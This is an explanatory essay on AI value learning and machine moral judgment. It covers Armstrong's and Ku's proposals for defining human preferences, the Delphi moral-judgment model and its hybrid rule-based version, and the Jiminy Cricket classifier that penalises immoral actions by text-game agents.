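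Armstrong replied that physicists want to predict events, which corresponds to learning the policy. Dividing the policy into values and mistakes is a further step, which predictions can't test. He also pointed out that a reasonable pair contains information the degenerate ones lack. For the cake-lover and the creature of habit, no action is a mistake, and for the cake-hater, every action is as bad as possible. A reasonable pair gives a different answer in almost every situation. It must be longer unless there is a short way to calculate people's mistakes from their behaviour, and nobody has found one.

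That supports the conjecture but does not prove it. A reviewer for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, complained that the paper's claims about people had no experimental support, which is a fair criticism of the conjecture. The critics' alternative has a similar weakness. Even if an AI system adopted the shortest explanation and that explanation were right, the person's behaviour could not confirm it, because the rival explanations predict the same behaviour.

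### Looking inside the agent

Knowing how someone makes decisions might help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only four tens can beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls instead of folding. Her call is consistent with two exactly opposite rewards. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have inferred from his confidence that she will.

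Anyone who could read Alice's algorithm could tell these apart. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5, while the other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below 0.5. But they would have to know that a variable named "card estimate" is an estimate from the cards, and the parts of a brain aren't labeled.

Armstrong later distinguished three levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers what the agent does in response to every input. White-box knowledge adds the steps of its algorithm, but without labels for the parts. Structured white-box knowledge adds those labels, such as which part holds beliefs, which holds preferences and which selects actions.

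Armstrong thinks simplicity is a good guide for choosing among the many algorithms that can produce the same behaviour, but he does not think it can determine how to label the algorithm's parts. Someone could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" in a diagram of the algorithm, and all the arrows would still fit. Someone could also label nearly the whole brain "action selector" and reduce beliefs and preferences to wires. This again describes the creature of habit, and it is simpler than a sensible description because nobody has to specify where one part ends and the next begins.

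Designers therefore have to add structural assumptions about what makes something a belief or a preference. One of Armstrong's examples is that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. When the canteen runs out of cake, the customer's belief about the menu changes within seconds, but their liking for cake may last for years. Under this assumption, a part of the brain that changes as soon as the waiter speaks is unlikely to hold preferences, so the swapped labels no longer fit. Other possible assumptions are that a particular behaviour shows a bias, that sudden changes in preference accompany personal crises, and that shouting and a red face indicate anger.

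A system cannot deduce these assumptions from observation, because the rival labellings fit every observation equally well, even observations of individual neurons. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong calls an assumption normative if it separates two planner-reward pairs with identical behaviour. People evidently share many of these assumptions. In *Normative assumptions: regret*, he notes that almost everyone considers anchoring a bias rather than a value.

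A system could get shared judgments like these from a network trained on people's opinions about which choices were mistakes. The network would be a component, since its errors would change which values the system attributes to someone. How much it would have to learn is unknown. Armstrong describes an optimistic scenario in which a few assumptions are enough to separate preferences from the rest of the mind, and a pessimistic one in which preferences, beliefs and biases are so entangled that even many labelled examples fail to separate them.

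### Armstrong's definition

If observation cannot settle what someone values, a procedure for finding values partly defines them. Armstrong illustrates this in *Learning values, or defining them?* with the 1986 World Cup match in which Maradona scored against England with his hand. Everyone knows the relevant facts, but whether Argentina "properly" won depends on whether the referee's decision or the rules define winning. Armstrong would have researchers ask whether a procedure is an acceptable definition of values. If they assume instead that it is approaching some true reward, they will try to make it converge faster.

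Armstrong proposed his own definition in a 2019 research agenda and explained it in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). His main structural assumption is that a person's preference at a given moment is whichever option they picture as better. Someone going to the cinema might imagine seeing the film with a friend and without one, and prefer the first. He calls this a partial preference because it compares small changes in a small model of the world.

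The next step combines many partial preferences into one utility function. The preferences come in different units, so Armstrong rescales each one to give the best outcome 1 and the average outcome 0, then weights it by how strongly the person feels. Suppose the customer would rate cake, salad and no lunch at 8, 2 and 2 for enjoyment, and at 0, 6 and 3 for healthiness.

| | Cake | Salad | No lunch |
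|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment, rescaled | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Health, rescaled | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total if health has twice the weight of enjoyment | −1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Total if health has half the weight of enjoyment | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

A customer who cares twice as much about health has a utility function that favours salad, whatever they actually eat. People also have preferences about their preferences. If this customer strongly wished to worry less about food, the procedure could reduce the weight on health, and the utility function might then favour cake.

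Armstrong admitted he had found no ideal way to rescale preferences, only several acceptable ones. He hoped such choices would change the outcome without making it much worse. He gave the whole approach a 10% chance of working and a 95% chance of producing some ideas that would help other methods.

### MetaEthical.AI

Ku's project defines a goal for an AI system in executable code. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku assumes that the program has unlimited computing power and a full account of cause and effect in the world in the finest detail, including inside adult brains. Ku draws a comparison with AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent that no real computer could run. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* outlines the steps.

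For each brain, the program first looks for a decision algorithm that the brain implements, with beliefs, preferences and rules for acting on them. The algorithm needs a translation from brain states to its own states. Letting the brain run and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm. Many algorithms could pass this test, so the program favors those that compress the brain's activity well, have coherent probabilities, choose effective means to their ends, and explain as much of the brain as possible.

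The preference for effective choices counts against reading the canteen customer as an anti-rational cake-hater, and the preference for explaining more counts against reading them as a creature of habit. Ku calls part of this "charity", a philosophical term for interpreting people as reasonable where possible. In Armstrong's terms, these criteria are structural assumptions.

The program also has to work out what the brain's concepts refer to. In Ku's theory, the simplest concepts refer to the brain's own sensory states, and more complex concepts combine these logically and causally, as in "the cause of these sensations". The customer's idea of cake can then refer to something in the canteen.

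In the third step, the program looks for higher-order preferences, the standards by which a person decides what to value or how to decide. The customer might think that a good preference should survive an honest look at its consequences. The program simulates all the ways the customer could develop and gives more weight to future versions that follow such standards well, are likely, and remain recognisably the same person. A version that comes to prefer salad after weighing the consequences counts for more than one that comes to prefer cake because of a pleasant smell, since Ku regards changes caused by things like a smell as distortions.

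Finally, the program combines the values of these continuations into a rational utility function for each person. It then produces the goal using a social welfare function, which is a rule for combining different people's preferences.

Writing the proposal as code made some errors easier to find. One reader pointed out that Ku's social welfare function ranked outcomes without measuring the distances between them, so it could not rank a middling outcome against an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed and planned to have it rank gambles as well. The error was in the function's specification, so more computing would not have corrected it.

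About 42% of the procedures had automated tests at the time, mostly the simpler ones. Ku knew of only one uncomputable part, the calculation of Kolmogorov complexity, and thought an approximation could replace it. The rest could still take an astronomically long time to run.

### What a network would approximate

Ku expects a practical system to make its best guess using heuristics and ordinary data about people, rather than by running this program on a brain. But Ku thinks the system needs an accurate concept of what those guesses should approximate. A learned judge would then be a heuristic, since a system with unlimited computing power could calculate the goal without the judge.

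Such a judge would be difficult to train because it would have no equivalent of AlphaZero's final score. Nobody can calculate what MetaEthical.AI implies for even one person. The judge would have to learn from people's statements and choices, and its developers could not measure how far its guesses were from Ku's definition. In practice, the system would act on those guesses much as it would act on a reward model's scores.

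Armstrong gives a more practical reason to have a definition, arguing that an AI system can generalise more easily from a theory of errors than from a list of them. Developers could add a list of exceptions to a system that learns from what people say, such as ignoring what patients tell their doctors about their diet. Armstrong's definition explains that these statements mislead because the patient is saying something different from what they picture as better. A system with that explanation has some basis for distrusting what a customer says about cake in front of a health insurer, even if insurers aren't on the list.

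### Whether there are preferences to find

Both proposals involve finding preferences in the brain, and several readers doubted that a brain has a separate part for them. One suggested that observers might calculate preferences from many features of a person, without the person's own algorithm calculating them. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting people, but thought they might still be a natural category once they were well defined.

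Another reader argued that an AI system would find the category by itself because the category is useful. For example, when hockey teams change ends at the start of the second period, an observer who knows what the teams want can immediately predict their new behaviour. Armstrong replied that people are equipped to see others this way and that a machine might not be. He regarded this as a question for experiments.

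*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the common practice of treating preferences as the basis of human values. *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* (2024) adds that values shift with context. Leaving a party early is usually fine, but perhaps not if it is your sister's bachelorette party. Armstrong's procedure can represent such a conflict by weighting the two considerations differently. He was more worried about situations people have never considered, where they have no preference to record, and he advised against moving into futures where familiar moral categories no longer apply.

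Ku replied to the doubters that a physical state really is a belief or a desire if it plays the right role in the brain. One critic objected that the same metal spring in a thermostat can switch on a heater or an air conditioner, so the thermostat's inner workings do not reveal which temperature it "wants". Ku answered that people, unlike simple devices, can represent the outside causes of their sensations, which gives their desires external objects.

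The critic's further objection is harder to answer. A being with unlimited computing power could predict a brain from physics alone and would have no need for beliefs or desires. Ku chooses the decision algorithm that best explains the brain, but someone has to decide what counts as best and how to weigh good compression against charity.

### Building in the wrong theory

Ku's choices rest on a metaethical theory, a theory of what moral claims are and what makes them true. One reader preferred an earlier proposal by Paul Christiano because it commits designers to less. That proposal would define the goal as whatever a simulated person decided after thinking for a very long time. The same reader worried that people adopt moral views to gain status and may then refuse to reconsider them.

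Ku replied that this problem is worse for Christiano's proposal, because simulating a whole person also simulates their biases. MetaEthical.AI is meant to follow only the changes that a person's own standards support. Ku also hoped that a program could check whether its theory matches what people mean by "ought", and revise it if not. One commenter on *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* supports this general approach, arguing that nobody has time to write down a complete ethics, so designers should write rules for what makes a rule good.

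The check would help only if the program identified people's concepts correctly, and the program would use the theory under test to identify them. Ku conceded that the program has to start from an adequate theory.

Armstrong's own work gives a reason to take the objection seriously, because it points to a different definition of human values from Ku's, and two careful definitions could recommend different futures for the same person. Ku suspects that most people's standards of reflection would lead them towards reflective equilibrium, a state in which their values and their views about those values agree. Armstrong distrusts this goal, and in the Future of Life Institute interview he imagined a version of himself who keeps trying to become more compassionate. That version comes to value insects as much as people, then rocks, and finally wants to remove people because they damage mountains.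 Ku's requirement that a continuation remain the same person is meant to prevent such drift, but a designer has to decide how strict to make it.

### The bitter lesson

A more practical objection is that hand-built structure may be the wrong way to make progress. The computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" of AI research is that general methods with more computing tend to beat systems built on human insight. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* applies this lesson to value learning. For years, image recognition researchers designed features by hand, but then much larger networks with almost no such features did better. The critic thought Armstrong's agenda looked like another list of hand-designed parts.

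Armstrong replied that image recognition has a criterion of success. Researchers can try a hand-designed feature, compare the results with the correct labels, and drop the feature if it does not help. Human values have no correct labels to compare with, and Armstrong said "the data has no opinion" on how strongly to simplify someone's preferences. He wrote his constraints to rule out disastrous ways of reading the data, which more data would not do.

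This reply holds in cases like the canteen. A larger network trained on ten million more lunches would predict lunches better, but the cake-lover and the cake-hater would still order the same food. For other parts of the agenda, the bitter lesson seems right. Working out what someone is picturing, or what they would say if asked, is a prediction problem with checkable answers, and Armstrong already left much of the grouping and extending of preferences to machine learning.

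Another commenter argued that the whole problem might come down to generalisation, which machine learning researchers already work on. A system could find every plausible way to extend people's judgments, construct cases where these extensions disagree, and ask people about them. The critic who had raised the bitter lesson replied that imitating people's answers more accurately would not make a system better than its teachers, and that people give poor answers about unfamiliar situations. The critic added that data cannot determine how to generalise beyond itself, and that even dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, helps because researchers know something about the shape of the categories they want. The critic accepted that people must supply the missing information and disagreed mainly about how much of it to write by hand.

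Large language models have since made the learned approach more plausible. Their training text includes many passages in which people explain one another's lapses, regrets and changes of heart, so a model can learn many structural assumptions without anyone listing them. Designers who rely on what the model has learned still assume that those explanations are mostly right.

### How to test the proposals

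Explicit models of rational action already work in small programs, such as one that infers a player's goal in the game Block Words, but nobody has built either proposal at scale. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong applied his procedure to a simple agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences, and came to suspect there was a cleaner way to combine them. By 2022, when he gave another podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he was working on how to extend concepts to new situations, for example how to decide whether an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog.

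Researchers could first test the procedure on artificial agents whose preferences and biases they had chosen. They would give it each agent's algorithm without labels and check whether it recovers the agent's preferences. They could add structural assumptions one at a time to see how many it needs, then test it on agents with kinds of bias that nobody considered when writing the assumptions. Comparing it with a network trained on the same data, but with no built-in definition, would show whether the explicit structure helps. For Ku's proposal, the agents would have to be small enough for a computer to calculate the goal exactly. Researchers could then train a judge to approximate that goal and measure its errors.

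Success would show that the procedure can find preferences designers built in, which is easier than finding a person's. Armstrong expects most people to reject any set of values a machine assigns to them, however good it is, which complicates the obvious test of asking whether they recognise the result as their own. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by showing people concrete decisions from his procedure and from a reward model trained on the same data, without revealing which is which. They would still have to choose whether to trust people's first reaction or their view after a week's thought, and that choice is itself a normative assumption.

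## Delphi: a learned moral judge combined with written rules

Delphi is a neural network that reads a short description of a situation and predicts how people would judge it morally. Its developers started from people's recorded judgments and added written rules later, whereas Armstrong and Ku wanted to define values before approximating them. The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021, and the public sent it more than four million queries. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes the network and a hybrid version that combines its judgments with rules based on ten moral principles.

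### The Commonsense Norm Bank

Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments that crowdworkers, mostly educated white Americans, made about everyday situations. Jiang and colleagues assembled the collection from four existing datasets, the largest of which supplied about 1.5 million examples, and used templates to turn the examples into questions and answers. In one format, the network takes a situation such as "helping a friend spread fake news" and returns a label (good, bad or discretionary) and a phrase such as "it's bad". In the other, it takes a moral statement and returns agreement or disagreement. The team produced false statements automatically by reversing true ones, such as "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" from "it is kind to protect the feelings of others".

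The developers began with Unicorn, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter T5 language model with extra training on common-sense questions. Moral judgments often depend on common-sense knowledge. For example, judging a suggestion that a child touch a socket with a coin requires knowing about electricity. The developers then trained Unicorn on the Norm Bank for about three days.

| Model | Accuracy on unseen Norm Bank questions |
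|---|---|
| Delphi | 92.8% |
| GPT-3, no examples in the prompt | 60.2% |
| GPT-3, with examples in the prompt | 82.8% |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 79.4% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 79.5% |

The comparison gives Delphi an advantage because the test questions came from the same datasets as its training questions. GPT-3 gained over 22 points from seeing a few examples, and Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the data. Much of the gap may therefore reflect familiarity with the question format and the raters' habits. The table also doesn't show how Delphi compares with current models, since the newest one it includes is GPT-4, from 2023.

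A harder test used 259 situations with added context. Delphi rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. Its accuracy on this test was 16.1% higher than GPT-3's. When the added context changed people's judgments, Delphi's judgments always moved in the same direction, but by the right amount only 74.5% of the time.

### Drums at half past twelve

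Delphi could also change its answer for no good reason. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports that it rated practising the drums at 12:00 and 12:15 as "okay" but at 12:30 as "rude". Torturing a cat in secret was "cruel", but doing it "if others don't see it" was "okay". Performing genocide was "wrong", but performing genocide "if it creates jobs" was "okay". The researchers explain the last example by saying that phrases like "creates jobs" usually accompany good actions. Delphi's training did not require it to answer related questions consistently.

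To measure social bias, the researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement as an error. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall and with about 6% of those about socio-economic groups, such as poor or homeless people. It made no errors on gender or sexual orientation. When the statements said that people *should* have each right, the overall error rate fell to 0.2%, so Delphi may have treated some of the original statements as claims about how the world is.

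The team then asked crowdworkers to correct Delphi's answers to 78,131 queries from the public, many of them about race, gender and other identities. Delphi+, a new version also trained on these corrections, disagreed with 0.7% of the original statements. Although this was an improvement overall, errors about religious groups rose from 0.22% to 0.44%. The original Delphi's answers also showed little knowledge of some other cultures. For example, it rated eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

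Some of these weaknesses persist in later language models. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two Chinese models on 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as often as verdicts changed when the same prompt was repeated. Retelling the conflict from another point of view changed 24.3%. The format of the request had an even larger effect, and the models gave the same verdict across all three formats tested in only 35.7% of cases.

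Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked 16 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, whether they agreed that people "should" or "should not" take a particular action. Four small models appeared to support the action 24% of the time with the first wording and 77% with the second. The commercial models were mostly steadier, but agreement between models fell from 73% to 59%. These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because someone can reject "they should not do it" without thinking they should.

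Trivial edits now seem to have little effect on models' moral judgments, but the way someone tells a story still affects them considerably. Social bias also persists. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) cites evidence that a person's social or demographic details can change a model's judgment. However, the two tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones.

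### How the hybrid reaches a verdict

Jiang and colleagues built Delphi-Hybrid to catch mistakes such as the one about genocide and jobs. It collects many judgments about a situation, finds conflicts between them, and discards some of the judgments before deciding.

1. A parser splits the situation into parts. "Mass genocide for greater good" becomes "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good". GPT-3 writes paraphrases of the whole phrase, and a filter removes any that change its meaning.
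2. Delphi labels the original phrase, the paraphrases and the parts as positive, neutral or negative. Each judgment becomes a node in a graph.
3. Written rules add more nodes. The rules come from ten principles by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". To apply them, a second network called COMET infers what probably surrounds the event, such as what the person wanted, and the program counts morally important words in the result.
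4. The program draws an edge between any two nodes that conflict logically. Two paraphrases with the same meaning conflict if Delphi gave them different labels.
5. An optimiser chooses which nodes to keep, and the most common label among them becomes the verdict.

The optimiser maximises

Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ *x*ᵢⱼ

where *x*ᵢ is 1 if node *i* stays and 0 if it goes, and *w*ᵢ is the node's weight. The second sum runs over the edges, and *x*ᵢⱼ can be 1 only if at least one of the two conflicting nodes goes. Keeping a node therefore earns its weight, and resolving a conflict earns 1 point. The team gave a weight of 3 to Delphi's judgments of the whole phrase and its paraphrases, and 1 to its judgments of the parts and to each rule. They chose these weights because they worked well on development data.

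For "mass genocide for greater good", Delphi's own answer was neutral. The table below is a simplified version of the paper's graph, with one rule node instead of six.

| Judgment | Source | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass genocide for greater good | Delphi | Neutral | 3 |
| Mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good | Delphi | Negative | 3 |
| Mass genocide in the name of the greater good | Delphi | Negative | 3 |
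| Mass genocide | Delphi | Negative | 1 |
| Achieve a greater good | Delphi | Positive | 1 |
| Do not kill | Rule | Negative | 1 |

Suppose the only conflicts are between the neutral judgment and each of the four negative ones. Keeping everything scores 12. Dropping the neutral judgment loses 3 points and resolves four conflicts, for a score of 13. Dropping the four negative judgments instead scores only 8. The optimiser therefore drops the neutral judgment, which was Delphi's original answer. Four of the five remaining judgments are negative, and the verdict is also negative.

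A simple vote among all six nodes would have given the same result. The full graph in the paper also has nine negative nodes out of eleven, so in this case most of the benefit came from asking several related questions. The optimiser matters more when the judgments are closely divided.

The hybrid's accuracy was 3.7% higher than Delphi's on morally charged queries from the public that had been difficult for Delphi, but 2.0% lower on ordinary Norm Bank questions. The paper does not establish the cause of the drop, but a harmless phrase such as "killing time" could easily trigger rules that count words. The clearer benefit for developers may be that they can trace a verdict to particular judgments and change a faulty rule without retraining the network.

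This design still relies on Delphi. With so few nodes, a computer can already find the best set to keep, and more computing would not correct Delphi's labels. The design also relies on COMET, because a rule can return the wrong label if COMET misreads the event.

### Letting the language model read only the facts

The hybrid still relies on a network for moral verdicts. In *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024) used a network for a narrower task. In their designs, GPT-4 reads a story and fills in values for its morally relevant features, such as how much damage someone did. A formula then predicts how acceptable people would find the action.

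They tested three variants on 148 stories about breaking a rule. In some, a person with an urgent problem jumps a queue. In others, a stranger offers a man called Hank money to damage a neighbour's property, or a child at a summer camp does a forbidden cannonball into a pool to escape a bee.

In the first variant, GPT-4 also chooses the features, and a linear regression learns from people's answers how much each one counts. The second uses features from earlier psychological studies, again with a regression. The third uses the same psychological features but passes their values to a formula from those studies. For the stories about Hank, the predicted probability that someone finds the damage acceptable is

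*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−γ(offer − β × cost of repair))

where γ and β are constants. No such formula existed for the pool stories, so the third variant uses a regression there too.

For example, with γ = 0.002 and β = 2, the formula gives 69% if the stranger offers $1,000 and the repair costs $300. If GPT-4 wrongly puts the repair cost at $600, the result falls to 40%. The formula makes the trade-off between money and damage explicit, but it includes no check on the numbers GPT-4 supplies.

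| Design | Accuracy | Average error in the predicted share of people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 84.3% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 chooses features, then regression | 83.3% | 0.10 |
| Features from psychology, then regression | 84.1% | 0.10 |
| Features from psychology, then existing formula | 84.1% | 0.11 |
| People rate the features, then existing formula | 88.1% | 0.08 |

The formulas did not make the yes-or-no verdicts more accurate, but they were much better at predicting what share of people would approve. If 55% of people accept an action and a model answers "yes", its verdict is right but its estimate of the approval rate is off by 0.45. Predicting this share is useful for value learning because a system should probably act more cautiously when people are split. Part of the improvement may come from fitting the regressions to people's answers to such stories, since GPT-4 answered without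 seeing any.

In a second experiment, villagers decide whether to use a powerful fishing hook that would wipe out the fish if too many people used it. The formula compares how well off everyone would be if nobody used the hook and if everyone who wanted to use it did. With GPT-4 supplying these values, the formula matched the majority verdict in every case, with an average error of 0.13. GPT-4 alone matched it in half the cases, with an average error of 0.44.

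GPT-4 calculated the effects on the fish exactly as the researchers had set them out, but people expected things to get worse already as the number of users approached the danger point. GPT-4's more accurate calculations therefore made the formula worse at predicting people's judgments. The accuracy figures favor a system that reproduces people's verdicts, including their factual mistakes, but designers have to decide whether they want that or the verdicts people would reach with the right facts.

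Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists have no formula for most moral situations, and that nobody knows how to make a system choose the right formula automatically. *Are You the A-hole?* (Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues, 2026) tries to cover a wider range of conflicts with one set of rules. It uses 600 divisive posts from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used. GPT-5.1 reads each comment and records whether the commenter thinks the poster caused harm, intended it, showed empathy and apologised. It also rates the quality of the comment's reasoning, and this rating determines the comment's weight. A solver then picks the set of answers to these four questions that conflicts least with the weighted comments, and a decision tree turns those answers into a verdict.

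This design's verdicts differed from the forum's official ones, which follow the most popular comment, in 62% of cases, and human evaluators agreed with the system 86% of the time. But no constraint links the four questions, so the solver is equivalent to a weighted vote on each. The results therefore depend heavily on GPT-5.1's opinion of what counts as good reasoning. Munir and colleagues say, for example, that one expert comment weighted 50 would defeat ten poor comments weighted 5 each, although those weights produce a tie.

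The decision tree itself is misspecified. If the poster caused harm by accident and showed neither empathy nor remorse, the verdict is "everyone sucks here", even if nobody else did anything wrong. Reading the comments more accurately would not fix this.

### Whose judgments does Delphi predict?

In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) gave Delphi standard psychological questionnaires about morality, reworded to suit its input format. Delphi put personal autonomy above religious and community values, and care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. Psychologists have found similar priorities among younger and more liberal Americans, who are common among the crowdworkers on the platform that produced much of the data. Delphi also rejected every statement that harming someone can be right for the greater good. Such a general profile may predict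 little about Delphi's response to a particular wording, as the public's example of genocide that creates jobs shows.

Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi represents a limited group and recommend collecting judgments from more of the world. Those judgments would help with questions like the one about eating with the left hand, but when groups disagree, someone would still have to choose whether to report each group's view, follow the majority or find a compromise.

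The philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan objected to the whole approach in an article for the Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation, calling Delphi's answers a statistical mixture of crowdworkers' opinions about similarly worded situations. An early version gave a negative judgment on violently mashing potatoes to feed one's children, apparently because people dislike violence. Delphi also labelled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children "okay", and "wasteful" only at $15 billion. Allen and Karlan criticised the developers for ignoring two decades of work on top-down and bottom-up approaches, including arguments that neither is enough alone.

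The developers have since largely accepted that last point. In their 2025 paper, they cite this literature and argue that learned judgments need top-down constraints to correct shared prejudices. They credit the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed looking for patterns in people's moral judgments and later argued that ethics must "work from both ends". Delphi-Hybrid's modest results suggest that learned judgments and top-down constraints are hard to combine.

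The Delphi paper says that the model describes moral opinions and does not prescribe them, in response to the objection that crowds should not decide what is right. It compares Delphi to the World Values Survey, which reports what people in different countries believe without endorsing it. The paper also warns against using Delphi as a moral authority or a source of advice.

This is a reasonable defence of the research, but a survey reports that, say, 70% of respondents in one country disapprove of something, whereas Delphi returned "it's wrong" with no mention of who thought so. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that critics objected to its developers presenting it as a future source of moral judgment. The defence also weakens once a system acts on the output. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to choose the more morally positive sentences for computer-written stories, and other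 researchers have used it to steer agents in text games. In such systems, a prediction of what crowdworkers would approve of determines what happens, whatever Delphi's developers intended it to mean.

### Can a consistency check catch a consistent error?

Comparing several answers works well if the judge's mistakes are unrelated. Suppose it has a 10% chance of misjudging each of three paraphrases. If the mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If a gap in the training data causes the same mistake in all three, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single answer.

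Written rules could help because they do not come from the same crowdworkers. But Delphi-Hybrid can discard a rule when Delphi is consistently wrong. In the example of six judgments about mass genocide, if Delphi labelled all four phrases that mention genocide as neutral, "Do not kill" would conflict with all four. Keeping everything would score 12 and dropping the rule would score 11 + 4 = 15, so the optimiser would discard the only judgment that counts against genocide.

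More rules would not necessarily correct the verdict. If each rule conflicts with the same four Delphi judgments, the optimiser's verdict follows the rules only when there are at least eleven of them, whereas a simple vote would need five. With the six rule nodes in the paper's full graph, a simple vote would classify the genocide as wrong, but the optimiser would not. Designers could give the rules more weight, but that would also make it harder to overrule a rule wrongly applied to "killing time".

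A recent experiment also found that a language model can become more consistent without judging better. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Google model to argue about 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model compared pairs of its own arguments and learned to write more like the winners. On ambiguous dilemmas outside the training set, swapping the order of the two options changed its verdict 14.3% of the time before training and 6.6% afterwards. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. When given each side's account of a personal conflict in turn, it still supported whoever was telling the story in 44% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training.

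That last test is also a consistency check, and it found a fault that swapping the options had missed. A consistency check can expose an error only if the judge's answers differ across the versions compared, so designers need to vary whatever might mislead the judge, including who tells the story. To find an error that appears in every version, they need an outside standard, such as the list of human rights used to identify Delphi's social biases.

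Jiang and colleagues point out that when nobody needs a single verdict, a system can also return the graph itself instead of having the optimiser settle the disagreement. In the altered genocide example, the graph would show four neutral judgments from Delphi and a rule against killing that contradicts them all.

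## Jiminy Cricket: a moral classifier that steers a game-playing agent

A moral judge can also run alongside an agent that has a different goal and discourage harmful actions just before the agent takes them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) tried this in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* with agents that earn points in text adventure games. They named the project after the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience.

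### Moral labels for 25 games

The team used 25 games by Infocom, a leading publisher of interactive fiction in the 1980s. The player types commands such as "open the door" and reads what happens. Students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking every line that produces a morally significant event. Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is. Killing a person counts as 3, theft as 2 and trespassing as 1.

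A bad label means only that the action has something bad about it, which other considerations might outweigh. In expert players' walkthroughs of the games, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were labeled bad, so an agent that learns only from points will learn some theft and violence.

The agent, CALM, has two learned parts. A GPT-2 language model proposes commands, and a second network estimates *Q*(*c*, *a*), the future reward the agent can expect from action *a* in context *c*. The conscience is another language model, RoBERTa-large, which the researchers trained on people's judgments of everyday situations. They used the games' own labels to set its threshold and measure the agent's behaviour, but not to train it.

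### The penalty rule

Before the agent chooses, the program adjusts the value of each proposed action:

*Q*′(*c*, *a*) = *Q*(*c*, *a*) − γ · **1**[*f*(*a*) > τ]

Here *f*(*a*) is the classifier's immorality score, and the bracket equals 1 if that score is above the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The researchers set τ to 0.39 and γ to 10. This value of γ is large enough to ban most flagged actions in practice.

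Suppose the agent is in a shop and has two options. Pocketing a brooch has a value of 6, because the agent can sell it later, and opening a door has a value of 2. CALM chooses at random, with probabilities proportional to e^*Q*.

| What the classifier flags | Value of theft | Value of opening the door | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 2 | 98% |
| The theft | −4 | 2 | 0.2% |
| The door | 6 | −8 | over 99.9% |
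| Both | −4 | −8 | 98% |

If the classifier misses a theft, the agent receives no penalty for stealing. A false alarm can also cause harm, because it steers the agent away from a harmless alternative. If the classifier flags every action, the penalties cancel out and the agent goes back to maximising points. The classifier is part of the design itself, since a faster computer would still apply penalties based on the same wrong scores.

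### What the classifier's mistakes cost

Hendrycks and colleagues ran each agent from five starting points in every game. They measured immorality as the total severity of everything bad the agent did to others in an episode, and progress as the share of the points still available from its starting point that it collected.

| Agent | Immorality | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| CALM with no conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
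| Penalty on choices, using the classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty on choices, using the true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Lower reward, using the classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Lower reward, using the true labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |

The classifier reduced immorality by 39%, with improvements in 22 of the 25 games. (The paper's text says 64%, but its tables contradict this.) The true labels reduced it by 96% under the same rule. The classifier's errors therefore account for the difference between its score of 1.90 and the true labels' 0.13, which is larger than the reduction the classifier achieved.

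One cause is that the classifier read only the command, in the form "I take the lamp", so it had no information about whose lamp it was. Given one immoral command and one other command from the games, it rated the immoral one as worse 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A current language model could read the whole scene and would probably do much better.

When the researchers subtracted ten times the raw score instead of using the threshold, immorality rose to 2.42 and progress fell to 3.08%. A classifier trained on different data, to predict how pleasant a situation is, also allowed more immoral behaviour overall, at 2.44, but less of the most serious kind.

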